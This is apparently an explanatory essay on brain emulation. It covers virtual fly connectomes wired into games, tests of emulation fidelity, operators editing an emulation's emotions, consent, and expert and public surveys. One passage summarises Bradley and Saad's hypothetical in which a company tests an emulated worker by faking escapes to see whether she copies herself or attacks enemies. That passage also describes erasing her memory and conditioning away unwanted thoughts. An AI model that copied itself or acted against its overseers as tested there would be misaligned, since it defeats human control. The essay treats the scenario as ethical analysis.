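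Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. But if using some of an animal's wiring is enough for a partial upload, Shiu's model was one before Eon gave it a body, and so were many other models in neuroscience. Eon deserves credit for connecting the parts, and signals in its fly pass through mapped pathways from sensing sugar to feeding, but the video can't show how much those pathways contribute to the fly's behavior. A better demonstration would compare the fly with one that has randomly shuffled connections.

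One argument for continuing to use crude models is that brains tolerate noise and injury, so an emulation might too. This is plausible for small, unrelated errors, which tend to cancel out, but less so for an error that affects every neuron in the same way, such as a missing neuromodulator. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can change how a person sees the world for hours while leaving nearly all of the brain unchanged.

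### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how little a realistic body can reveal about the brain model behind it. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

Brunton and colleagues randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The combined creature walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless", and say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system equally well, because all the learning took place in the artificial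 network that controlled the legs.

The experiment shows that lifelike walking is no evidence of a lifelike brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial network trained on fly movements. The experiment does not show that Eon's connectome is equally useless, because Eon sends sugar signals to sugar-sensing neurons rather than random ones, and the neurons it reads have known roles in the behaviours they trigger.

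### The male fly connectome and the games

On 3 September 2026 Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners released the connectome of an adult male fruit fly's central nervous system. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) gives its size as 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. The connectome includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, so researchers can trace a path from the eye to the leg muscles. When they compared it with the female connectome, they matched 7,319 cell types, of which only 114 differed. Another 262 types occurred only in the male and 69 only in the female.

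Within days, hobbyists had connected models of the male fly to video games, often with code written by AI. Mark Unthank, who got a model to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts, said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do" (Business Standard, *From dancing to playing poker*, 2026). In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, the fly model runs Mario into walls (Leong, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, 2026).

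In some of the games, the fly's character can be harmed. In Doomfly, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, a fly model plays the 1993 shooting game Doom. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* explains that the program converts each frame into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals to the model's light-sensing neurons, and converts activity elsewhere in the model into commands to move, turn and shoot. When an enemy hits the character, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the model's memory centre. In living flies, these neurons help with learning to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. Wormuth warns that there is no evidence that the model is learning to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of whether it could learn such associations.

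Some people online called this torture. But only the game's enemies hurt the character in Doomfly, because viewers of Wormuth's stream all watch the same session and cannot intervene. A Minecraft version by Evan Smith, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, comes closer to letting users hurt a virtual fly. Qubit reports that attacks are among the fly model's inputs in this version, so a player who hit the fly would presumably stimulate its neurons.

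GeekWeek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* reports that another maker added a "fear" mechanism triggered by a growing shape. A programmer decided what counts as danger and how the fly responds to it, so the fly's retreat is not evidence that the connectome produces fear. Wormuth's pulse is less arbitrary, because he sends it to neurons that carry warnings in a real fly. But he could have sent the same pulse whenever the character opened a door, and the model's connections would have changed in the same way.

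Even people who doubt that the flies can suffer may dislike the games. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) reports "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about the games, although he thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient. Someone else felt sorry enough for the flies to build them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Sandberg's principle of analogy would support some caution here, but it is meant for models that might share the original animal's mental processes.

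### Whether the virtual flies are conscious

Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and he gives technical reasons for doubting what the demonstrations appear to show. Most of those whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its maker said it had learned a single track and could not play others, so it makes little use of what the fly "sees". Other makers train a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome itself until it gives the desired result, so the fly's wiring has little to do with the outcome.

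He also notes that the connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each cell. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* compares the connectome to a metro map, which shows the lines and stations but not who is on the trains. The comparison fits the connectome better than the games, because a running model does have activity passing between its neurons, although programmers have had to guess much of what determines the timing of that activity.

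These points are strong evidence against the claim that anyone has uploaded a fly. They do not by themselves show that the models feel nothing, since a poor copy of a fly might still have some experience. Mineault would need a theory of consciousness to rule that out, but the main theories give little reason to think the models have experience. A functionalist like Chalmers has no reason to attribute a fly's experience to a model that lacks the fly's inner organisation, and Pelczar would find that even the model's inputs and outputs do not match a fly's. Seth and Searle would doubt that even a perfect model was conscious. So someone can think that living flies may well be sentient and still see no more reason to worry about Doomfly than about other artificial networks of a similar size.

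### Telling an emulation from a look-alike

Reaching the banana shows that a fly can perform a task, but an emulation has to match the original in both its behavior and its internal workings. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose testing human emulations at two levels. Some tests would compare patterns of activity in the network, such as how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and which neurons fire together. Others would compare memory, language, planning and movement. A higher score is not always better, since an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have trouble reading.

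Tests of neural activity can reveal faults that are hard to see in behaviour. If a program advances in time steps that are too long, its simulated neurons may fire together when real ones would not. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging an emulation's fidelity, and a perfect score would not settle whether the emulation feels anything.

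One useful test of a brain model is whether it predicts brain activity that the modellers did not use to build it. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system, connected them according to the connectome, and trained the network to detect motion. They did not train it on recordings from neurons, yet it predicted the responses of many of the real cells. This is more impressive than reproducing recordings the model was trained on. A script that only chose between walking and grooming could not make such predictions.

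Researchers can already compare how a worm's brain and a model of it respond to the same disturbance, a method that would also test Mitelut's predictive emulators. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how the signals spread through the brain. Although the wiring of all 302 neurons had been mapped, models based on it did not reliably predict how one neuron would affect another. Part of the discrepancy came from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, which supports Mandelbaum's point about what a connectome omits.

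New situations can also expose a look-alike. The Beat Saber fly fails as soon as the music changes. Eon's engineers could put sugar and a bitter substance in the same place, or cover their simulated fly in dust just as it starts to eat, and compare its choices with those of living flies. A programmer could write a rule for each known case, so the experimenters should keep the cases secret until the model is finished.

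The most relevant test for emotion is whether a threat has effects that outlast it. In 2015 William Gibson and colleagues repeatedly passed a shadow over fruit flies in an enclosed arena. The flies walked faster and hopped more as the shadows continued, and stayed agitated for a while after the shadows stopped. Shadows also drove hungry flies away from food, and the flies took longer to return after more shadows. A simple reflex would have ended with each shadow. Gibson and colleagues concluded that the flies had a lasting internal state with some features of fear, but did not claim that the flies felt afraid.

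They found that a leaky integrator could describe this state. In a simple version,

A(t+1) = λA(t) + u(t)

where A is the level of alarm, u is 1 when a shadow passes and 0 otherwise, and λ is the fraction of the alarm that remains after each step. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that the fly returns to its food when A falls below 0.1. After one shadow it would stay away for 22 steps. After five shadows in a row, A would reach about 4.1 and the fly would stay away for 36. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a brief threat can affect behaviour long after it has gone, and why several threats have a longer effect than one.

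Eon's fly could not take this test, because it has no escape behaviour and largely lacks lasting internal states. The test would also be easy to cheat. A programmer could add the single number A from the equation to the short script, and the virtual fly would then stay away from its food for about the right time. Researchers would therefore have to look beyond behaviour, find out what maintains the alarm in living flies, and check that the same thing maintains it in the model.

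Drugs offer one way to do this. In 2016 Farhan Mohammad and colleagues reported that flies keep closer to the walls of an arena when they are stressed, and that diazepam, a drug for human anxiety, reduces this behaviour. Diazepam strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons, so modellers could imitate the drug by strengthening every connection that uses GABA. If a stressed virtual fly then moved away from the wall without being programmed to, that would be evidence that something in the model works as anxiety does in a fly, and much better evidence than the banana video.

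## Changing an emulation's emotions from outside

If modellers can calm a stressed virtual fly by strengthening some of its connections, whoever runs Ana's emulation could calm it in much the same way. They could do this without a drug and, unless the law or the software stopped them, without permission.

### Ways to change how an emulation feels

Suppose the Tuesday emulation is anxious and an operator wants to stop it from being anxious. The equation for the emulated brain, s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t), b(t); θ), shows where the operator can intervene.

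| What the operator changes | Example | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, x | Move the emulation to a quiet virtual garden, or arrange a call from Ana's daughter | Comforting, threatening or isolating someone |
| Simulated body, b | Slow its pulse or lower its stress hormones | Beta blockers and hormone treatment |
| Parameters, θ | Make some neurons respond less to a signalling chemical | Psychiatric drugs, roughly |
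| Brain state, s | Overwrite the activity or synapses behind the anxiety | Electrical stimulation of the brain, which is far cruder |
| The whole program's state | Load a copy saved before the anxiety began | None, though amnesia has some of the same effects |

An operator can control everything an emulation sees and hears, whereas people control only part of one another's surroundings. The operator also sets how fast the emulation runs. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* notes that software brains could easily run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, a visitor who paused for one second before replying would keep the emulation waiting for eleven and a half days, so the speed setting alone could make it lonely.

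Drugs are a closer match for changes to the simulated body and the brain model's parameters, but a drug wears off and acts on every cell that responds to it, whereas an operator could permanently alter a single circuit. The operator could also send the brain model the signals of a calm pulse while the simulated heart raced, which would be a more thorough deception than Valins's false heartbeat.

Resetting is the least like anything that happens to people. Someone who forgets a terrible week still has the body, and often the mood, that the week left her with. A restored emulation has neither. It cannot complain about what the operator did to it during the missing week, because it has no memory of the week and no injuries from it. (Whether it is the same person as the emulation it replaced depends on which account of identity is right.)

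### A worked example

A toy model shows how these interventions differ. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let m be the strength of an anxious mood, and let x be 1 while something worrying is going on and 0 otherwise:

m(t+1) = 0.9m(t) + 0.2x(t)

This has the same form as the equation for the fly's alarm. At each step, nine-tenths of the mood remains and any current worry adds 0.2. If the emulation starts calm and the worry continues, m goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542, and settles at 2, where the tenth lost at each step equals the 0.2 that the worry adds. If the worry then ends, the mood halves about every 6.6 steps.

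Suppose the operator raises 0.9 to 0.95 and leaves the surroundings alone. Under the same constant worry, the mood settles at 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4, twice as high as before, and takes about twice as long to fade. The emulation would probably blame the worry for how bad it felt, since nothing it could see had changed.

Setting m to 0 calms the emulation at once, but if the worry remains, m rises back above 1 within seven steps, so the operator would have to keep resetting it. Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 would work better in the long run, because the mood would then settle at 1 instead of 2.

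After the worry ends, the equation has no input, so each value of the mood depends only on the value before it. In that sense the mood is purely internal, but the operator can still choose how long it lasts or remove it. Knowing that an emulation's feelings come from its own processes therefore doesn't tell us who controls them.

A real mood involves many numbers, and an operator might not know which of the billions in a brain model to change. Engineers who had copied a brain without fully understanding it could not edit its emotions precisely. They could still change the emulation's surroundings or reset it, which requires no neuroscience. They could also try random edits, keep the ones that worked, and reset the emulation after each failure.

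### The case of Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that does this. They argue that alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals match human values, could involve badly mistreating any system with interests of its own.

In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind wants digital workers who will not turn against humanity. It scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation, Emma, with many of her settings at the volunteers' average. An average of many brains does not work like a brain, so at first Emma's thinking is too disordered for her to have beliefs or desires. The engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic. After another million or so, she can think coherently.

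OpenMind then investigates what she wants. It often makes her believe that she has escaped, to see whether she copies herself or tries to exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. A largely automatic process makes her stressed, anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. Once her goals are acceptable in ordinary conditions, the engineers put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to check whether the goals last. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values.

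Some of what they do is pleasant for Emma. Running her while she sleeps costs money, so they reset her to a rested state instead. They find that she does many kinds of office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a nice holiday, although she has had neither.

Bradley and Saad list ten kinds of wrong that OpenMind would have to avoid or justify. The most obvious one for Emma's emotions is suffering, which includes her fear, her bereavement and her confusion while her mind is half-formed. They allow that causing suffering is sometimes right, as in surgery, but hardly any of this suffering is for Emma's benefit. They add that she might suffer "alien harms", forms of suffering that humans cannot undergo or imagine, because her training has made her mind so different from a normal one.

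Several of the other wrongs involve consent. OpenMind deceives Emma, brainwashes her, monitors her thoughts and sells her labour. She could not agree to most of this in advance, since the tests work only if she doesn't know about them. The process also raises questions of identity, because it creates and deletes many copies. Bradley and Saad say that a person might survive losing some memories, but that nothing of the person remains when the engineers delete a copy completely. OpenMind could hardly claim self-defence, because many of the copies it deleted were too confused to threaten anyone.

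The company might offer to make up for all this with pleasure, which an operator could supply directly. Bradley and Saad give three replies. First, companies would be unlikely to pay for it, just as most shoppers don't pay extra for meat from animals that had good lives. Second, compensation doesn't cancel a wrong. Someone who punches a colleague can't excuse it by pointing out that he once helped her get a pay rise. Third, giving pleasure to a later copy doesn't compensate the earlier copies that suffered.

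They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until someone has solved these problems. They don't predict that anyone will treat a typical emulation like this, or claim that aligning such a mind ethically is impossible or even unlikely. Their story also assumes that by 2080 the science of consciousness strongly supports the view that a perfect emulation would be conscious, but they think the argument holds without that assumption. They consider it unreasonable to give less than a 1% probability to Emma's interests mattering as much as a human's, and even at 1% her treatment would need to be justified.

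One objection is that much of Emma's suffering results from how OpenMind builds her. Ana's emulation would start with fifty years of memories and settled values, so nobody would have to spend millions of years making it coherent. An operator who ran a faithful copy of Ana, told it the truth and let it live as it chose would avoid most of the ten wrongs. Emma's case is therefore better evidence against manufacturing emulations as products than against emulation in general. But a company that sold the labour of Ana's emulation would have the same tools as OpenMind and many of the same reasons to use them.

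### Painkillers, distressed emulations and ownership

Sandberg would use some of these tools to protect emulations, and he thinks his virtual painkillers might work much better than real ones. Ars Technica objects that relying on them assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. An emulated rat that feels no pain can still be frightened or bored, and a grieving human emulation may have no pain signal to block. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, says he also wants researchers to give emulations a high quality of life, and that virtual worlds might need improving because they are too boring. Bradley and Saad warn that disabling Emma's pain system from the start would probably make her function worse. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, although a virtual body need not be so fragile.

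A broader kind of painkiller would deal with all kinds of suffering. In *Digital Suffering*, Saad and Bradley propose creating only those advanced digital minds whose experiences people can read from their functional states. Operators would monitor these states and prevent any that indicate suffering. Saad and Bradley use a version of the dancing qualia argument to link the states to experiences. They think the strategy suits brain emulations especially well, presumably because researchers already know much about which states indicate suffering in living brains. In their later paper, they are less hopeful about using it in Emma's case, because her states during training are far outside the normal human range and OpenMind has more reason to prevent the *appearance* of suffering than suffering itself.

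The strategy also conflicts with privacy. In 2010, io9's reporter proposed a list of rights for emulations, including the right to conceal one's mental states and the right not to have one's code manipulated against one's will. An operator who prevented all suffering would have to violate the first right constantly, and the second if the emulation objected. An emulation could waive these rights, but then it matters whether its consent is genuine.

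Some emulations may be unable to give consent. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted by io9, compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental disabilities, and said they would have no representative on any ethics committee. Sandberg says an emulation might have rights and still have an existence "not worth experiencing", or be unable to say what it wants. Its internal activity might give some guidance. He told Ars Technica that if an emulation's activity looked like an epileptic seizure, it was probably not conscious. States like Emma's early ones, which resemble dreaming or psychosis, would be more worrying.

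BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's concern that researchers might end up with many emulation "patients" whom they are not allowed to switch off, who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. This seems to overstate the resources needed, because an operator can pause an emulation, which no hospital can do for a patient. A paused emulation feels nothing, needs only storage space and does not deteriorate while it waits for a treatment. But if nobody ever finds a treatment, pausing is hard to distinguish from a painless death, and Sandberg asks whether people should store such emulations indefinitely.

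For emulations that can look after themselves, Sandberg suggests legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help keep others out. These measures would stop a company like OpenMind from treating an emulation's brain as company property, but would give less protection against an electricity supplier, a repair technician or whoever runs the virtual world. An emulation who owns her hardware might also misuse the power to edit herself when in severe distress, for example by deleting every memory of someone who had died.

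### Chomanski on vulnerability

Chomanski raises a different problem with Sandberg's proposal, which is that somebody has to enforce it. He adapts a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one being is extremely vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An emulation is less vulnerable if the thing matters less, if several independent sources can provide it, or if rules limit the other's discretion.

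Chomanski uses a thought experiment to decide when it is acceptable to make someone this vulnerable. It involves a hidden implant that lets another person change its wearer's moods, intelligence and personality by remote control, or kill her. A genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but Balthasar will control the child's implant for life. Chomanski argues that he may accept if everybody always acts justly, but not if everybody is cruel. Most people in our world are neither, so Chomanski concludes that whether Balthasar may accept depends on what their institutions give them reason to do.

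He doubts that a central authority would do the job well. Politics could corrupt a licensing system for making emulations, and the officials who enforced a law for emulations would be as self-interested as the people they regulated. He cites several studies that found mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. The US Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most.

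His alternative is for private agencies to compete to protect emulations, which could earn money to pay them. An agency that neglected its clients would lose them to a rival, so it would have a selfish reason to treat them well, and rivals would have a reason to look for neglected emulations. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. Animal emulations could not sign contracts, but the law might let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

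His evidence shows at most that some existing institutions work badly. It doesn't show that private agencies would do better, and he offers no record of how such agencies have performed. He admits that countries might also compete to attract emulation research by weakening their definitions of abuse, and that he doesn't know how to prevent this.

Competition also requires customers who can judge what they are buying and leave if they don't like it. An operator who can raise or lower an emulation's anxiety can probably also make it trust its current company. Leaving is difficult too, because an emulation that moves to another company cannot be sure that the old one has deleted its copy. A copy left behind would remember deciding to leave and find itself still there. Outside inspectors with the power to search the old company's machines would help, but they would probably require some central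 authority. A minimum legal standard, with competition above it, might therefore work better than either alone.

### When changing a feeling is care

Suppose that the Tuesday emulation wakes in a panic because a technician has set the carbon dioxide in its simulated blood too high. Correcting the value is care, because it repairs a fault, benefits the emulation, and is what the emulation would ask for if it could think clearly enough. Suppose instead that the emulation is anxious because it has discovered that the company plans to sell it, and an operator lowers the anxiety, perhaps by changing the same carbon dioxide value, so that it will stop asking to leave. This is manipulation, even though the emulation feels better.

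A change can't be judged only by how the emulation feels afterwards. Emma's imaginary holiday is pleasant, but OpenMind gives it to her because it makes her a better clerk, and it works only if she believes something false. Her case suggests asking whose interests the change serves and whether it depends on deception. The discovery about the sale suggests also asking whether the feeling alerts the emulation to something true that it needs to know. Fear of a real danger is useful, and an operator who removes the fear but not the danger leaves the emulation less able to protect itself.

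Grief is a less clear case. If Ana's husband has died, the emulation's sorrow fits the facts, but there is no danger for it to escape. A friend who sits with it and talks about him changes its mood through what it understands and remembers. An operator who halves the sorrow overnight bypasses its understanding and memory. Some people would welcome this, as many bereaved people welcome sleeping pills, while others would feel that they had lost part of their love for the person who died. Whether a change works through reasons or direct editing can't alone settle whether it is acceptable, because an operator can give false reasons, and doctors prescribe antidepressants, which don't work through reasons. Much therefore depends on what the emulation itself would choose.

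### Consent before, during and after

On Sunday, before the scan, Ana could sign a form that lets the operator reduce severe distress in any emulation made from her. On a branching account, both emulations continue the woman who signed, so each can regard the decision as its own. On a biological account, the signature belongs to someone else, and is at best like a parent's consent to treatment for a child, which doctors respect only within limits set by the child's interests. Emma's case is worse still, because she isn't any of the thousands of volunteers who agreed to the scans, and their consent to a scan didn't cover years of induced fear.

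Even if the emulation *is* Ana, a form she signed on Sunday shouldn't override what it says on Thursday. Patients can change their minds about surgery until the anaesthetic takes effect. The form would be most useful if the emulation turned out too damaged to express a wish, much as some people write instructions in case they develop dementia. Chomanski notes that if identity survives the process, people could also hire a protection agency before the scan, when nobody yet has the power to edit them.

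Consent from the emulation is better evidence, provided that it understands the change, has a real alternative and can refuse without punishment. An operator who supplies its electricity and its whole world can make refusal very risky without saying anything. Bradley and Saad argue that the standard for consent should be higher when a treatment mainly benefits someone else. Doctors demand much stronger evidence of consent from a person who wants to give a kidney to a stranger than from one having a routine operation for her own good. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation that consents at one stage may not consent later, after the process has altered its mind.

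If an emulation refuses a change to its emotions, the operator can restore it to the moment before the request and try a different wording, which is impossible with a human patient. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, for example, the chance of at least one yes in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The emulation that agreed would sincerely say that nobody had pressed it, and the recording of that last conversation would support its claim. A useful rule would therefore require the operator to record every reset and to count a refusal from any attempt.

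If an operator makes an emulation more compliant, it may then say it is glad he did. Bradley and Saad point out that this consent comes too late to authorise the change that produced it. They also discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft from a later paper by Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its makers design it to want to dive into the sun, collecting data, and it regards the mission as the free expression of its deepest values. Bradley and Saad doubt that creating it this way is acceptable, even though it never wanted anything else, partly because such a being may have no chance to reflect on its values and change them. Emma is less like Sun Probe than OpenMind might hope, because her engineers cannot install loyalty at the start and have to replace values she already has.

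An emulation's approval after a change to its emotions can still be evidence that the change was good for it. Many people whose depression lifts after treatment are glad they were treated, and others take their gladness seriously even though the treatment made it possible. But treatment doesn't guarantee approval, and some patients complain that the drugs leave them numb. An emulation's approval is evidence only if it could have disapproved. If the operator's edit would have made it grateful for anything, including a worse life, its gratitude shows that the edit worked but not that the edit was good for it.

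An emulation's operator could test whether it would welcome a change to its emotions in a way no psychiatrist could with a patient. The operator could save a copy of Ana's emulation before reducing its grief, run the altered version for a month, then wake the unaltered copy and let the two talk. If the copy said it would like to become like the altered version, its opinion would be worth more than the altered version's, because nobody had edited it. But the operator would have to wake someone in the worst of her grief to ask, and if she said no, the two emulations would disagree about which of them should keep running.

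## What philosophers, scientists and the public believe

Someone might believe that Ana's Tuesday emulation is conscious but is not Ana, or doubt that it feels anything and still want the law to protect it. Most surveys about emulation cover only one of these beliefs, so their results are easy to misread.

### Philosophers on survival

The best-known result comes from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One of these, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27% survival, in the full results described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). The 2009 survey had no such question,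 so nobody knows whether opinion has shifted.

The question doesn't specify whether the emulation is conscious, or whether the replacement happens at once or over many years. Philosophers who think the emulation would feel nothing would answer "death", but so would those who think it would be a conscious new person, so the 54% is not the share of philosophers who think emulations lack minds. Branching theorists have no obvious answer to choose, and neither do followers of Parfit who think survival is the wrong thing to ask about. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that their options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

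The survey also asked about a teletransporter, which destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey's finding that 40.1% considered this death and 35.2% survival. Philosophers were almost evenly divided about the teletransporter but chose death for uploading by two to one. One likely reason is that the teletransporter produces a living brain. Anyone who objects to copying will reject both procedures, but someone who doubts that a computer can be conscious has a reason to reject only uploading. This is a guess, because the survey didn't ask for reasons and not everyone answered both questions.

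The survey asked which kinds of thing have some conscious members, and about 39% of respondents included future AI systems. This was the closest it came to asking whether an emulation would be conscious. The category covers machines that are nothing like a brain, so the figure for emulations could be higher or lower.

### People who preserve brains

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people and received 22 responses between April and June 2025. They asked what respondents thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible.

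| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be revival, with continuity of experience | 13 |
| Lean towards that view | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards the view that it would not be | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be | 4 |

73% at least leaned towards revival and 23% at least leaned against it, but there were so few respondents that each accounts for between four and five percentage points. Respondents who would never want biostasis themselves were told to imagine how someone who had signed up for it might answer, so some answers may be guesses about another person's opinion. The options also combine revival with continuity of experience, so they don't suit people who expect one without the other or who think continuity doesn't matter.

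The 73% and the philosophers' 27% are not directly comparable because the two groups answered different questions. They also have different stakes in the answer. A person who thinks uploading is death has less reason to spend a career preserving brains that perhaps only an emulator could revive. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect, and several of them work for or run organisations that preserve people or plan to. Another co-author, Michael Cerullo, has defended the branching account of identity.

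One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was. If a future survey asked emulations whether they had survived, their answers would therefore mainly reflect what the original people believed.

McKenzie and colleagues report that about half the respondents to a survey of cryonicists, people who want to be preserved at low temperatures, thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. According to *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The writer found this baffling and asked whether respondents would really be as willing to take a 1% risk of dying now as to impose the same risk on the simulated person in 200 years.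 Most people care less about their distant future even without an upload, so the 43% may reflect what respondents thought they ought to feel.

### Neuroscientists on memory

An emulation could hardly be Ana if the scan missed her memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey that asked neuroscientists where the brain stores memories. Between August and October 2024 the survey received 312 responses, 33 from specialists in the physical traces of memory and 279 from people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. In total, 230 respondents finished it.

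They asked whether long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed. But only 45.6% agreed that someone could in theory read a specific memory, such as a password, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that recorded individual molecules, while 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5% chose measurements of the brain's changing activity.

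The rest of the survey concerned brains preserved with chemical fixatives and then cooled. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that a brain preserved perfectly in this way would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. Few answers were near the median. They clustered around 10% and 75%, so neuroscientists are better described as split than as moderately doubtful.

The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that researchers could in theory use a detailed map of an animal's brain to build an emulation that reproduced its long-term memory behaviour. The survey defined emulation much as Sandberg and Bostrom do. The median estimate was 40% if the researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from the animal's own cells. This suggests that many neuroscientists think a map leaves out something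 individual about how a brain's cells behave. For Ana, that would be a reason to have her brain activity recorded before the scan.

The median respondent thought there was an even chance of an emulated worm by 2045, an emulated mouse by 2065 and an emulated human by 2125. For the human, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. These dates are very rough. Respondents had to choose from a short list of years, and the 10% and 90% dates for a human are 125 years apart.

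Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have reduced this problem. The specialists' median estimate for decoding memories was 30%, against 50% for the conference group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to disregard the moral and philosophical consequences. A neuroscientist could therefore answer 90% to the emulation questions and still believe that the emulation would feel nothing, or that it would be someone else.

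The biostasis practitioners and the neuroscientists answered an identically worded question about connections, so their answers can be compared directly. Seventeen of the 21 practitioners (81%) agreed, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists. The gap would have almost disappeared if two fewer practitioners had agreed. People who preserve brains therefore seem to hold roughly the same view as neuroscientists about how the brain stores memory.

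Doctors appear more sceptical about revival. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). The physicians imagined a patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with brain structure intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be possible one day. This is lower than any of the neuroscientists' medians, but the question covered personality as well as memory, and revival by any method, with no separate figure for emulation. Kendziorra and McKenzie co-wrote all three of these reports and work for organisations that preserve people, so a repeat by researchers with no stake in the answer would be useful.

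### The public on protecting digital brains

The Sentience Institute, a US research group that studies who and what people care about morally, runs a repeated national survey on artificial minds. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers the first rounds, from 2021 and 2023. Respondents rated their moral concern for eleven kinds of artificial being on a five-point scale. "Exact digital copies of human brains" scored 3.33 in 2021 and 3.43 in 2023. In the 2024 round, the average across kinds of AI was 2.94. Although these scores come from different years, they suggest that people care more about a copied brain than about a typical robot or program.

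The phrase doesn't say whose brain was copied, whether the copy is conscious, or whether anyone is running it. An exact digital copy of a brain could be a file on a disk, so some respondents may have pictured a medical record and others a person like Ana's emulation.

The rest of the survey is mostly about AI in general, although the definition respondents saw in a 2023 supplement lists "virtual copies of human brains" as one example. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results of that supplement, which surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July. Most agreed that torturing robots or AIs is wrong. About half agreed that if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer, people would have to respect its personhood. Because that question assumed the model could suffer, it didn't measure whether respondents expect AI to become sentient.

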